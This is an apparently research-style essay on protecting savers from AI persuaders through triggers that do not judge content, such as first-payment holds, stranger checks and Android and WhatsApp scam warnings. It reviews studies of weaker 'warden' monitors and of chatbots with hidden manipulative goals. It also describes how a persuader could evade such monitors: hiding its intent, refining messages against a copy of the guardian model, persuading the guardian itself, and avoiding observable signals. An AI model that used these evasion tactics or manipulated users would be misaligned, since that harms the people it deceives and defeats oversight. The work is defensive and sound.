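# Triggering protection against manipulation without judging what the persuader says

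## What a content-independent trigger is

A content-independent trigger is a rule that starts a protective measure without anyone judging whether the people or machines talking to the user are honest. A bank applies such a rule when it delays the first payment to every new payee, whether the payee is a plumber or a thief. Messaging services, forums and corporate security teams use similar rules, mostly against spam, fake accounts and intruders.

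Content-independent triggers matter for AI safety because the persuader may be an AI system more capable than whatever protects the listener. A protector that reads the conversation may fail to tell sound arguments from manipulative ones, but it can still detect that a stranger has made contact or that a large payment is about to leave an account.

The persuader is the person or AI system trying to change the beliefs or actions of another person, the user. The guardian is the AI system, device or institution that monitors the user's interactions and can start protective measures.

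Suppose a saver has 100,000 in the bank and an AI persuader is trying to get it. The persuader can write every day for months, and it argues better than anyone the saver knows. A weaker model, the guardian, runs on the saver's phone. It can see contacts and messages, and it can request a hold from the bank, which delays a payment so that the saver can still cancel it. The persuader has no access to the account, so its simplest plan is to persuade the saver to send the money. This would be a self-effected transfer, a payment made by the deceived victim rather than by a thief with access to the account. Every identity check would pass, because the saver really is the one paying.

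### From signal to outcome

This kind of protection has four stages. The first is a signal, which is something the guardian can observe, such as a payment to a payee the saver has never paid before. The second is the trigger, a rule that acts on the signal, for instance "any first payment above 1,000". The trigger starts a structural measure, a protection that works without refuting the persuader, such as a hold, a spending limit or a second person's approval. The last stage is the outcome, when the saver cancels or the payment goes through. Computer security uses similar terms. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Definitions*, a glossary for people who write intrusion alarms, calls a visible event an "observable", which may be benign or malicious, and the query logic that acts on it an "analytic".

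A trigger is separate from the measures it activates. Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, describes how Lobste.rs, a link-sharing forum with about 2,000 active users a month, restricts new accounts. Accounts up to 70 days old cannot invite other users, post links to domains the site has not seen before, or suggest edits to stories. The trigger is the age of the account, and the measures are the restrictions. The owner could keep the trigger and soften the measures, for example by holding a newcomer's links for an hour, or could apply the same restrictions based on a different trigger.

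Separating the trigger from the hold matters because either can fail without the other. If the saver loses the money, perhaps no trigger fired, or perhaps one did and the hold ran out with the saver still convinced. A better trigger rule would fix only the first problem. Likewise, good evidence that holds change people's minds doesn't show whether a hold will start on the right day.

*Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021) divides content moderation into six phases, including detection, which finds material that may break the rules, evaluation, which decides whether it does, and enforcement, which acts on the decision. A guardian with content-independent triggers either goes straight from detection to enforcement or leaves evaluation to someone better placed, such as a relative who must approve a payment. A former Yahoo employee described a similar handover to Pfefferkorn.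 When a group was confirmed to be sharing child abuse imagery, staff identified the other groups its members belonged to and recommended those groups for human review. Staff did not need to read the groups' content to select them, because the reviewers would do that.

### Degrees of content-independence

Triggers differ in how much of the conversation they use. Those that use the least rely only on metadata, which is data about a message rather than its content, such as who sent it, when, how large it was and how many came before. Such a trigger might fire when an unknown number first writes to the saver, or when one contact goes from two messages a day to forty. Kamara and colleagues describe a similar method for fighting spam, in which a provider acts when the volume or size of an account's messages departs from what it classes as normal. They add that metadata analysis keeps the guarantees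 of end-to-end encryption as long as it happens only on the user's device and does not store, use or send decrypted messages.

The boundary of this category is not entirely firm. Pfefferkorn points out that a picture counts as content in the body of a message but as metadata when it is an account's avatar.

Other triggers depend on the type of action the user is about to take, such as paying a new payee, changing a password, or installing software that gives a stranger control of the screen. These triggers don't require access to the conversation, so the saver's bank could use one without knowing that the persuader exists.

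A trigger on the type of request comes closest to judging content, since the guardian has to read the message to find the request, but it does not have to decide whether the request is reasonable. *Detecting Asks in Social Engineering Attacks* (Dorr, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that extracts both the "ask", what the sender wants the recipient to give or do, and the "framing", the gain or loss meant to make the recipient comply. If an email's sender claims to be stuck at an airport and wants $500, the money is the ask and the plight is the framing. A content-independent trigger would use only the ask, so it would fire whether or not the airport story were true.

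The detector uses rules to find the main verb of each clause, look it up in lists of giving and performing verbs, and discard past and progressive forms, so that "we sent you this email" does not count as a request. It then assigns the verb's object to one of 13 categories, such as money, credentials or personal details, and raises its confidence if a link accompanies the request. Dorr and colleagues tested it on 20 emails containing 472 clauses. In the best configuration, two thirds of the clauses it marked as requests were requests, but it found only 41% of all the requests in the emails.

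That second figure would be unacceptable for a guardian, but it comes from a small test of hand-written rules, and current language models should recognize requests much better. Indirectness is harder to fix. Dorr and colleagues cite a line telling the reader that they "can reference" their gift card, which is a request phrased as a statement. A persuader that leads the saver to propose the payment may never make a request at all.

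In American law, a rule can be independent of content even if someone has to read the message to apply it. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022, text on FindLaw), billboard companies challenged a city code that was stricter on signs advertising things located elsewhere than on signs advertising things on the same site. An appeals court held that the code was content based, partly because an official had to read a sign to apply it. The Supreme Court reversed, relying on the example of solicitation. Someone must hear speech to know whether it asks for something, but a restriction on asking can apply regardless of topic or viewpoint.

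The Court was concerned with government suppression of speech rather than with a guardian being outargued, but its conceptual point applies here too. So does the same opinion's warning that a rule does not become neutral by replacing a forbidden subject with a "function or purpose" that achieves the same result. "Any request for money" is a content-independent trigger, but adding "that plays on fear" makes it depend on content, because someone must then judge how the message persuades, and the weaker guardian may again be outargued.

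### What online services do without reading

The best survey evidence on protection without content comes from online platforms, where Pfefferkorn draws a slightly different distinction. Pfefferkorn calls a technique content dependent if the provider must be able to access users' files and messages at will, and content oblivious otherwise. User reports count as content oblivious, because someone else brings the message to the provider. This distinction depends on whether the provider needs that access, whereas a trigger is content-independent if it doesn't need to judge what the message says. A phone guardian that scans messages for requests for money would therefore be content dependent in Pfefferkorn's terms, but still content-independent in the sense that matters to the saver, since it never has to decide who is right.

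Between April and June 2021, Pfefferkorn sent the survey to 58 people connected with more than 50 companies and organisations. The analysis covers 13 respondents from 11 of those organisations, whose services ranged from Lobste.rs to WhatsApp, which had about two billion users. All 13 relied on reports of abuse from users or outsiders. Nine used metadata, and nine used automated content scanning.

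The nine providers used metadata similar to what the saver's guardian could collect. All nine looked at the account's name, its IP address and how often it acted. Most looked at its age, and five looked at the user's social graph, the record of who is connected to whom. All nine used metadata against spam and bots, and eight used it against phishing and malware.

Pfefferkorn asked providers which of three techniques (content scanning, metadata or user reports) they found most useful against each of 12 types of abuse. User reports led for nine types, and scanning led by a wide margin for child sexual abuse imagery. Metadata led for none, though it tied with the other two for spam and came first for bots among the nine providers that also scanned content. For phishing and malware, the category closest to the saver's problem, five respondents chose user reports, four chose scanning and one chose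 metadata.

These results are less comforting for a guardian than for a platform that wants to encrypt its messages, because they depend heavily on user reports. Users report only when they suspect something. The saver trusts the persuader and so will not report it. However, the providers were ranking ways to detect abuse, where detection often leads to a ban or a deletion, and far weaker evidence is enough to trigger a one-day hold. The survey was also very small. Pfefferkorn recruited largely through personal contacts, the sample leans towards large American companies, and the questionnaire did not define "most useful", so a gap of one or two votes means little.

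ISD's 2025 brief, *Online Safety Regulation and Private Online Communications State of Play*, describes metadata analysis as already widely adopted. In *Privacy-preserving Moderation of Illegal Online Content* (2025), Stockwell, Wake and colleagues find that malicious actors can evade current detection on social media and encrypted services in many ways, and recommend layering several techniques.

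### Errors, and signals a persuader can avoid

A trigger can raise a false alarm by firing on a harmless interaction, as when the guardian holds the saver's payment to a new roofer, or it can miss a harmful interaction by not firing. Reducing false alarms often increases misses, and vice versa. WhatsApp, for example, labels messages that users have forwarded many times, but as Kamara and colleagues observe, people also forward things because they are interesting.

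False alarms matter more when the base rate, the share of all interactions that are harmful, is low. Fraud statistics can make this rate look higher than it is. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) studied texts that phone users had forwarded to a spam-reporting number and found that more than 40% were scams. People forward texts that already look wrong to them, so the share among all texts must be much lower. A guardian on a phone also has to process ordinary messages, such as dentist's reminders and family chats, and when harm is rare, even a good trigger fires mostly on innocent events.

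A persuader who knows the rules can also cause misses by suppressing avoidable signals, which are those it can suppress and still reach its goal. A link in a text message is avoidable because a scammer can leave it out and rely on conversation. According to *An Overview of 7726 User Reports*, mobile operators' systems are better at catching scams that contain links, most of the reported scam texts contain none, and conversational scams such as the "wrong number" message get through. An unavoidable signal is one that the goal itself produces. For example, a persuader who wants the saver's money can't get it without money leaving the account.

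Signals that take effort to suppress fall between these poles. Summiting the Pyramid, a project of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, ranks signals of intruders on Windows computers in five levels. The lowest level contains values an attacker can change trivially, such as a file name or an IP address. The next three contain, in ascending order, traces of the attacker's own tools, traces of tools already present on the target's system, and behaviour common to some ways of carrying out an attack. The highest level contains behaviour that is unavoidable however the attack is carried out.

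The project's worked example is an alarm that looks for a program file called adfind.exe. An intruder can defeat it by renaming the file. If the alarm instead checks the original name stored inside the file, the intruder has to rebuild or edit the program, which is harder but still quite possible.

The guardian may miss an unavoidable event that happens somewhere it doesn't monitor, which is why the ranking has a second scale for the sensor that records the event. For example, if the saver withdraws cash at a branch, the money leaves the account without passing through the phone. An unavoidable event can also be ambiguous. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Detection Engineering* pages define an "ambiguous technique" as one whose observable characteristics are not enough to determine intent. A payment is ambiguous in this way because theft by persuasion and buying a car both produce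 an outgoing transfer.

It is prudent to assume that the saver's persuader knows every rule on the phone. Banks explain many of their checks to customers, and the saver may tell the persuader which warning has just appeared. Knowing the rules, the persuader can write from a number the saver recognises, leave out links and send few messages. It still needs a transfer to empty the account, but it can influence when the saver pays and how much at a time. Can the guardian rely on triggers the persuader knows about, and if so, how much of the 100,000 do they protect?

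## Why a weaker guardian might not judge the argument

A guardian that could tell honest persuasion from manipulation would have little need for content-independent triggers, because it could let the roofer's invoice through and warn the saver only about the thief. Theory gives good reasons to doubt that a weak guardian could do this against a strong persuader, but several experiments from 2026 had better results than the theory would suggest.

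### How a persuader can defeat a reader

The persuader writes the text that the guardian has to judge, so it can try to hide its intent from the guardian. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how hiding intent affects persuasion. They asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which they had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. On a search page that put sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote those titles, 61.2% did. When the chatbot also had to hide its intent, participants' accuracy at identifying the promoted books fell from 17.9% to 9.5%, but the share who chose one also fell, to 40.7%. Concealment therefore removed about half of the chatbot's advantage over the search page.

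This partly favours the guardian, since a persuader that has to look harmless loses some of its force. However, the readers here were shoppers with no particular reason to look for manipulation, and the chatbot had only one conversation to sell a book. The saver's persuader has months, so it may be able to make up for the lost pressure through repetition.

If the saver's guardian runs on a publicly available model, the persuader could also practise on a copy of that model until its messages pass. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had several language models write and refine evidence for false claims over multiple rounds, then showed the result to seven models. These seven resisted crude misinformation, but the refined evidence raised their belief scores in the falsehoods by 93% on average.

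Even a very capable guardian would lack a clear standard to apply, because people disagree about which messages are manipulative. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), pairs of people who marked the same transcripts for persuasion, deception and related behaviour reached a kappa of 0.27. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) had two members of its own research team label the tactics and hidden incentives in 100 chatbot replies. Their kappa was between 0.35 and 0.49, and a language model that labelled the same replies reached a kappa of at most 0.11 with them.

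Other studies found more agreement. *CogManip* (2026) found a correlation of 0.459 between the manipulation scores that an AI judge and human annotators gave to 1,680 dialogues, which the researchers regard as support for the judge. Agreement was much higher in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), where two coders reached a kappa of 0.78 on whether a message contained manipulation. But the chatbot in that experiment followed a script that called for blatant flattery and invented memories, and a persuader trying to avoid notice would choose less obvious tactics.

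Checking facts is a more precise task than spotting manipulation, but a persuader can mislead with statements that are mostly true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot arguing for conspiracy theories raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and by 4.55 points when its instructions required accurate arguments. A guardian that forced the persuader to stop lying would therefore remove much of the effect, but not all of it. Some of the remaining effect may have come from false claims, which still made up 5.9% of the constrained chatbot's claims.

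Software can also look for signs that someone is using the truth selectively. *DECOR* (2026) describes an audit that breaks deceptive answers down into specific distortions of the underlying information, and the audit outperformed earlier methods that look only at a model's output. Such an audit would be harder in the saver's case, because the guardian has to know the risks of an investment to notice that the persuader has left them out.

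Finally, the persuader may persuade the guardian itself. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), a model that answered a question correctly on its own answered it wrongly after reading a persuasive passage. Its confidence jumped from the right answer to the persuader's instead of shifting gradually. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026) cites earlier work in which sustained pressure led models to assert that the Earth is flat. Larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade, according to research cited in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), so a guardian small enough to run on a phone would probably be more vulnerable.

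The guardian does have some advantages, including that it can watch the conversation without taking part, which seems to matter. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models gave up correct answers less often than incorrect ones, and it advises users who want to correct a model to present the dispute as an evaluation task in a new session. A guardian could always work this way, assessing each exchange afresh so that the persuader cannot wear it down.

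A model that is weak at persuading is also not necessarily weak at resisting persuasion. In *AREG*, Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim had frontier models try to extract resources from one another in a negotiation game. Skill at persuading correlated only weakly (0.33) with skill at resisting. Defenders had a systematic advantage, and asking for verification protected them better than refusing outright.

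A rule on first payments doesn't need these advantages. The bank's records show whether the saver has paid an account before, and no message can change that. The persuader may find a way to avoid the rule, or convince the saver to wait out the hold. But it can't get an exception by persuading the guardian unless someone has given the guardian the power to grant one.

### Evidence that weak readers help

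*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for letting the guardian read the conversation. Its "warden" is a second language model that follows a conversation between a user and an AI. After each of the AI's messages, the warden either stays silent or sends the user a private warning of two or three sentences with one piece of concrete advice. It cannot block anything. It is instructed to look for signs such as false urgency, guilt, impersonated authority, pressure that grows when the user resists, and attempts to get around established procedures.

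In the user study, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI's help. They chose which candidate to hire, how much file access to give a coding assistant, which strategy to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. In two of the four decisions, the AI was an adversary with a hidden goal, such as steering the participant into a fund with high broker's fees. The adversary was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

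With a warden, the adversary's success rate fell from 65.4% to 30.4%. The reduction was 45 percentage points in the investment scenario, 39 in the file access scenario and 38 in the board pitch scenario. In the hiring scenario it was 19 points and not statistically significant.

Wachowiak and colleagues then replaced the user with language models in a simulation benchmark called COAX-Bench. Its 14 scenarios include a fake researcher asking for classified files and a sandboxed AI asking its operator for internet access. Within each of seven model families, the most capable model played the adversary and the least capable played the target. The adversary succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the target, and 10.8% with a warden as capable as the adversary.

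The weakest wardens achieved almost nine tenths of the reduction that the strongest ones did. This is a serious problem for the view that a weaker guardian should not judge what it reads. A likely explanation is that a warden can help by noticing that someone meets every objection with more pressure, which takes less skill than showing that their claims are wrong.

When the AI was honest, the warden's errors lowered the share of good decisions participants made by 8.6 points in the user study and 14.8 points in simulation. In the hiring scenario, the warden often wrongly flagged discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering, and in the investment scenario it flagged an honest broker's interest in expected returns as suspicious. Some of these errors did little harm. For example, when the warden flagged a justified request for folder access, participants usually offered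 the assistant specific files instead.

This harm would matter more if manipulation were rarer than in the user study, where half of the scenarios were adversarial. If only one conversation in 1,000 were adversarial and the warden's effects stayed the same, the warden would prevent three or four bad decisions and spoil about 860 good ones over 10,000 conversations. Content-independent triggers also raise many false alarms for every real one, but a hold on an honest payment delays the saver's decision, whereas a mistaken warning may change it.

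### How far the warden result carries

The conversations in these experiments lasted only 9 to 11 turns with people and 8 in simulation, so the adversary had no chance to build a relationship or come back the next week. A persuader with months available could try repeatedly and would need to succeed only once. If it had a 30.4% chance of success each time and the attempts were independent, three attempts on the same person would give it about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once, roughly what it achieved in one attempt without a warden. Real attempts would not be independent, since the saver might learn from the warnings and the persuader from its failures.

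The adversary also had no reason to evade the warden. Its general prompt, printed in the appendix, instructs it to persuade the other party, sound natural and keep its messages brief. The prompt does not mention a warden, and the paper describes no attempt to optimise the adversary against one. In the simulations, the targets had instructions never to reveal the warden's advice, so the adversary could not learn from their replies that it had triggered a warning. The saver has no such instruction and might reveal a warning, and a persuader could avoid most of the tactics the warden looks for, such as urgency and guilt.

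The researchers tried to strengthen the adversary by giving it the target's personality scores and answers to some knowledge questions. This made no significant difference with people or with models, so the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when a persuader becomes much better at its task.

Several of the scenarios also made it easy to check the adversary's advice. In the investment scenario, participants knew each fund's payoff probabilities, and in one conversation the warden correctly told a participant to stick to the expected-value calculation. By contrast, the saver's persuader might offer a share in a private business, or a friendship, and the guardian would have no independent information about either.

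In the file access scenario, the warden may not have needed to judge the argument. In one correct warning, it objected that the assistant was asking for the user's whole home directory, which a website project does not require. A rule that fires on any request for the home directory, whatever reason the assistant gave, would have caught the same message. It would not have fired when an honest assistant asked for the website folder, a request the warden wrongly objected to.

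It also remains unclear why the warden worked. Wachowiak and colleagues name three possibilities: the warden's presence may make users more careful, any alert may do so whatever it says, or users may follow the specific advice. If an interruption is enough, a rule-based trigger that ignores the argument could provide it, but if people need to hear what is wrong with a particular offer, whatever writes the warning has to understand that offer.

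In the simulations, the adversary's success rate was 23 points higher when the warden could send only a fixed notice of risk than when it could explain its concerns. But the models playing the user followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, and the user study did not include a fixed notice. The warden also sent the fixed notice only when it had judged the conversation risky, so the comparison tests the wording of an alert, not its timing.

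### Recognising manipulation and resisting it

A guardian that reads the persuader's messages can be right about the persuader and still fail to protect the saver. Warnings are supposed to make people notice manipulation so that they resist it, but in several experiments, noticing it did not reliably lead people to resist.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten fixed points, the chatbot used a manipulative tactic, such as flattering the participant or favouring one brand, and the participant then faced a choice. A separate model monitored the chat. For some participants, an animated dog beside the chat barked and showed a warning whenever this model detected a tactic.

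Participants without any protection followed the chatbot's steer 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those who saw warnings they could dismiss. When choosing between two hotels, 50% of the unprotected participants picked the more expensive, worse-rated one, compared with 13% of those who saw the warnings. But the warned participants did not seem to recognise more manipulation. Everyone could flag suspicious messages, yet 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones, and the groups did not differ significantly in flagging or in how much manipulation they reported afterwards.

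The researchers had expected the warning to work best when participants had to write a reply before continuing. Compliance in that group was 63.0%, not significantly different from either the unprotected group or the group with dismissible warnings. Each group had only 30 people, nobody had to pay for the hotel they chose, and the chatbot did not adapt to the warnings. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a measure protects people better because it requires more effort from them.

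People can also become better at spotting promotion without becoming significantly less likely to be swayed by it. In one of the e-book experiments, Salvi and colleagues told participants that the chatbot would promote some titles, and labeled those titles "Sponsored". Accuracy at identifying the promoted books rose to 35.1%, but 55.5% of participants still chose a promoted book, which was not significantly below the 61.2% who did so without a label.

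The DISARM interface, which Smith and colleagues tested on 488 people, gives much fuller explanations. Participants asked a chatbot with a hidden harmful goal for advice. For example, the chatbot might nudge someone towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. DISARM tagged manipulative replies, highlighted the phrases responsible, and explained the tactic and the incentive behind it. Participants without the interface moved 15.30 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point belief scale, while those with it moved 3.30 points, or 78% less.

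But DISARM did not have to detect the manipulation, because the chatbot had to choose its tactic before writing each reply and the interface displayed that plan. Smith and colleagues used this setup to test the explanations separately from a detector's accuracy. They had also found their own trial classifier unreliable. The experiment is therefore good evidence that correct explanations help people, but not that a guardian could produce them from the text alone.

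The interface also changed what participants thought of the chatbot more than what they planned to do. The two groups differed by 0.85 standard deviations in how ethical they considered the chatbot, but by 0.52 in whether they intended to act on its advice. Even with the interface, participants offered no resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%.

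Outside the laboratory, warnings changed behaviour less. In *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), 45 frequent chatbot users installed a browser extension that checked each reply for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery, overconfidence and invented facts. It recorded problems silently for a week, then displayed them for a second week, when it flagged 43.9% of replies. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 users said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. But they questioned, checked or corrected only 8.7% of flagged replies in the first week and 10.8% in the second, and the difference was not significant across participants. Most flags concerned minor problems in ordinary chats, so this was a weaker test of resistance than a conversation with an adversary.

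The field study also revealed a risk specific to guardians that read what the persuader says. If a persuader gets past such a guardian, the guardian appears to the saver to have endorsed it. The extension displayed "No issues detected" under replies that passed its check, and one participant said this made them "feel more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". Participants also reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often during the second week, although the kinds of tasks they were doing may have changed as well.

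A hold works even if the saver doesn't recognise the manipulation, but it gives them no reason to change their plans, so an explanation may be most useful during a hold.

### The missing comparison

No known experiment tests a content-reading guardian and a content-independent trigger against the same persuader. The closest evidence comes from tests of measures that require no judgment about the particular conversation. In simulation, Wachowiak and colleagues instructed the target to be sceptical and watch for manipulation. This performed competitively, though several of the wardens did better.

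Poonsiriwong and colleagues briefed two groups on manipulative tactics before the tasks began and gave them no warnings afterwards. Compliance in these groups was about 60%, between the rates with no protection and with dismissible warnings. The difference from the unprotected group was not statistically significant, but with 30 people per group the study could easily have missed a real effect. A phone could show a similar briefing whenever a stranger first writes to the saver, without reading the message.

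DISARM's first notice was also partly independent of what the chatbot said. It always appeared after the chatbot's third reply, but it named the kind of pressure in that reply. Smith and colleagues tested all parts of the interface together, so nobody knows how much of the 78% reduction came from the interruption and how much from the explanations.

In a fair comparison, the persuader would know which guardian it faced and could adapt over many conversations. The comparison would also have to measure the money lost and the honest payments delayed or abandoned. On the current evidence, a weak reader is useful against a persuader that isn't trying to evade it, but its value against one that is trying remains untested.

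The saver's guardian could therefore use both approaches. A suspicious reading of the conversation could start a hold or add an explanation to one already running. A reassuring reading should never cancel a hold that a payment rule has started, and the phone should not show that reading to the saver. The payment rule would then still apply even if the persuader fooled the guardian about the conversation.

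## New and unknown contacts

A guardian that starts a protective measure whenever a stranger contacts the saver can act before the persuader has built any trust, and without reading any messages. How well this protects the saver depends on how the guardian defines a stranger. It could use at least four tests, and under some of them a persuader can stop counting as a stranger within minutes.

### What "new" can mean

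The simplest test is whether a number or account is missing from the user's address book. A phone can check this instantly without sending data anywhere. But a persuader can easily defeat the test by asking the user to save its number or by imitating a number the user has already saved. Scammers can use internet-based calling systems to change the displayed caller ID, according to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026). The test also produces many false alarms, since few people save the number of every courier and dentist who might call.

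Another test is whether the user and the persuader have communicated before. This requires access to the user's call and message history, which is often split between several apps. A persuader can pass the test with one harmless exchange, such as an apology for texting the wrong number.

The age of the account is harder for a guardian to check, because only the platform has its creation date. The Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Online Messaging and Conferencing Services* (2026) requires messaging services to give users details about accounts outside their contact list, including the account's age and country of registration where applicable. A persuader can't easily change a creation date, but it can open an account and wait, or take over an old one. Opening a new account costs little. EFF's *How to* guide for WhatsApp users explains that registration requires a phone number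 and a six-digit code sent by text, and that WhatsApp doesn't accept internet numbers such as Google Voice. Each new account therefore needs a SIM card, but a persuader can use one account to approach many people.

Identity verification takes the most effort, both to do and to fake. A platform can compare an account holder's details with government records, or two people can confirm each other's identity directly. *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* (Kleidermacher, 2025) describes a tool called Key Verifier, which lets two people confirm their encryption keys by scanning codes on each other's phones. If someone later takes over one person's number and uses it on a different device, the other person's phone stops showing that contact as verified.

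However, a verified identity does not make someone honest. *WhatsApp tests new safety prompt before you chat with strangers* (Bîzgă, 2026) reports that about 60% of risky WhatsApp conversations start from business accounts, whose logos and verification badges can make people less cautious. This figure is only a rough indication, because the article doesn't define "risky" and Bîzgă writes for Bitdefender, which sells protection against such messages.

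### Android's in-call protection

Google built an address-book test into Android to counter a screen-sharing scam. The caller pretends to be from the victim's bank, persuades the victim to share their phone's screen, and then guides them through a transfer or copies their banking details.

The phone shows a warning if the user opens a participating financial app while sharing their screen and talking on a call with a number that is not in their contacts. The warning includes a button that ends the call and stops the screen sharing. A user who wants to carry on has to wait 30 seconds first. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* presents this pause as a way to disrupt the false urgency these scams depend on.

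The warning does not seem to depend on anything the caller says. Android Authority's *Google could soon save you from screen-sharing bank scams (APK teardown)* (2025) reports that the pre-release code checks the contact list, the screen sharing and the app in the foreground, and has a setting that apparently lists the banking apps to monitor. The 30-second delay would therefore be the same however persuasive the caller is. Requiring all three conditions also spares most innocent calls, since few people open their banking app while sharing their screen with a stranger.

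These narrow conditions also leave gaps. If a caller persuades the user to save the number, one condition is no longer met, at the latest on the next call. A caller who dictates the payment details aloud doesn't need to see the screen. If the saver's persuader only writes messages, the warning will not appear, however much money the saver sends.

Android also blocks some actions outright during calls with people outside the user's contacts. The user cannot turn off Play Protect, Google's scanner for harmful apps. On Android 16, the user also cannot install an app from outside the official store for the first time, or grant an app accessibility permissions, which can let it read and control the screen. Sharma (2026) reports in *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* that Google extended the block to developer options, a menu of advanced settings, on December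 1, 2026.

These blocks are designed to limit the harm from false alarms. Android Authority's *These new Android tools could stop scammers from robbing your loved ones* (2025) notes that accessibility services already running before the call keep working, and that people can still help their grandparents over the phone because the rules exempt saved contacts. But the blocks last only as long as the call. A scammer could explain which setting to change, hang up, and call back ten minutes later, though the user would at least have those ten minutes without the scammer on the line.

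### Rollout and results

Google announced the banking warning in May 2025 as a pilot with three British banks, Monzo, NatWest and Revolut. By December 2025 it had extended the warning to most major UK banks and started pilots in Brazil, India and the United States, where its partners included JPMorganChase and Cash App.

According to Google, "thousands of users" in the UK pilot hung up on calls that might otherwise have led to large losses. This is encouraging, but the pilot had no control group. Some of those users would have hung up anyway, some of the scammers may have called back, and some of the calls may have been honest. Google also did not report how many people saw the warning, so we can't tell whether most of them hung up or only a small minority. A better test would show the full warning to a random half of users and a version without the pause to the other half, then compare how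 much money each group later reported stolen.

Google does not seem to have published a newer result for this warning. The 2026 figures concern related features and have similar weaknesses. Sharma reports that Fake call detection, which looks for scammers impersonating people in the user's contacts, flagged more than one million suspected calls between its launch in June and the start of December. This figure doesn't show how many flags were correct or what users did next. In October, *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) quoted a Banco do Brasil representative who said the bank's collaboration with Google had produced "meaningful results" against fraudulent calls but gave no numbers.

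### How messaging services treat strangers

When a stranger writes to a WhatsApp user, the app offers to block or report the sender and suggests checking their profile and country code. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp launches new safety tools for group chats to enhance user security* adds that the sender can't see whether the user has read the message until the user replies or saves the number. If someone outside the user's contacts adds them to an unfamiliar group, WhatsApp shows a summary of the group and mutes it until the user decides to stay, according to BetaNews' *WhatsApp launches new tools to stop scammers*. The user can leave without opening the chat.

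A persuader can avoid rules about incoming messages by getting the user to write first, for instance by putting a phone number in an advertisement. WhatsApp responded in 2026 with a warning that appears when a user tries to start a chat with a number they have never messaged. The warning shows the country where the number is registered, whether the user has saved it, and any groups the two have in common, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp now pauses before you message unknown numbers*. The user then chooses whether to continue. WhatsApp has not explained exactly what triggers the warning. It may not appear for a saved number, and it can raise a false alarm about a friend who has a new number.

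Some newer tools use the stranger test to select which conversations an AI system reads. In August 2026, WhatsApp was testing a model that runs on the user's phone and checks messages from unknown contacts for scams (WABetaInfo, *WhatsApp is testing Scam Alert as a limited beta feature*, 2026). Google Messages is adding an optional service in which cloud-based Gemini models assess conversations with unknown senders. On the newest Pixel phones in the United States, an AI system can answer calls from unknown numbers and ask follow-up questions when the caller is vague.

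These tools switch on when the sender is not in the saver's contacts, whatever the messages say, but the protection they then apply does depend on the content. This keeps the software out of most private conversations and limits its mistakes to chats with strangers. However, once the saver has added the persuader to their contacts, no warning appears and no model reads the messages, even though the saver would most need help during a long conversation with a trusted contact.

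Singapore requires several of these protections. Under its code, which took effect in August 2026, a messaging service must get a user's consent before an unknown account can add them to a group. It must also let users silence, filter or block messages from outside their contact list and, once it detects suspicious activity, limit how many new conversations an account can start. The police can specify how a stranger's name and picture appear until the user saves the account. The code covers seven services, including WhatsApp, Telegram and Apple's iMessage. Singapore Law Watch says they must have measures against unknown contacts in place by January 31, 2027.

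No published study appears to measure how much any of these rules reduces losses. Singapore may provide the first useful evidence, because its police count scams by the channel they began on. But the country is changing its rules on SIM cards, bank calls and advertising at about the same time, so it will be hard to attribute a fall in scams to any one change.

### Strangers who do not look new

A persuader can avoid seeming new by using the account of someone the user knows. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports 391 cases in the first half of 2026 in which scammers approached the contacts of compromised WhatsApp accounts. They typically asked for an emergency loan or claimed to have trouble with a bank transfer. These cases made up 66.6% of social media impersonation scams. Victims usually discovered the deception only when they checked with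 the account's real owner, after the money had gone.

An attacker may need little more than another act of persuasion to take over an account. Bîzgă describes a scam that begins with a request to vote for a child in an online competition. The victim enters a verification code on a convincing website, believing that it confirms the vote. The code lets the attacker register the victim's WhatsApp account on another device, and the attacker could then use it to write to the victim's friends.

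The 391 cases were only about 2% of all scams reported to the Singapore police in those six months, but that share could rise. Most scammers could still approach people as strangers without much difficulty. If messaging services make that harder, more scammers will have a reason to borrow an identity.

Better identity checks can close part of this gap. With Google's verified financial calls, when a call appears to come from the user's bank, the phone checks with the bank's app whether the bank is really calling and hangs up if it isn't. This works only if the bank participates and the user has installed the app and signed in, and it does nothing about a caller who claims to be someone other than the bank. Key Verifier could reveal that a friend's number has moved to a different device, but only to users who had already scanned that friend's code.

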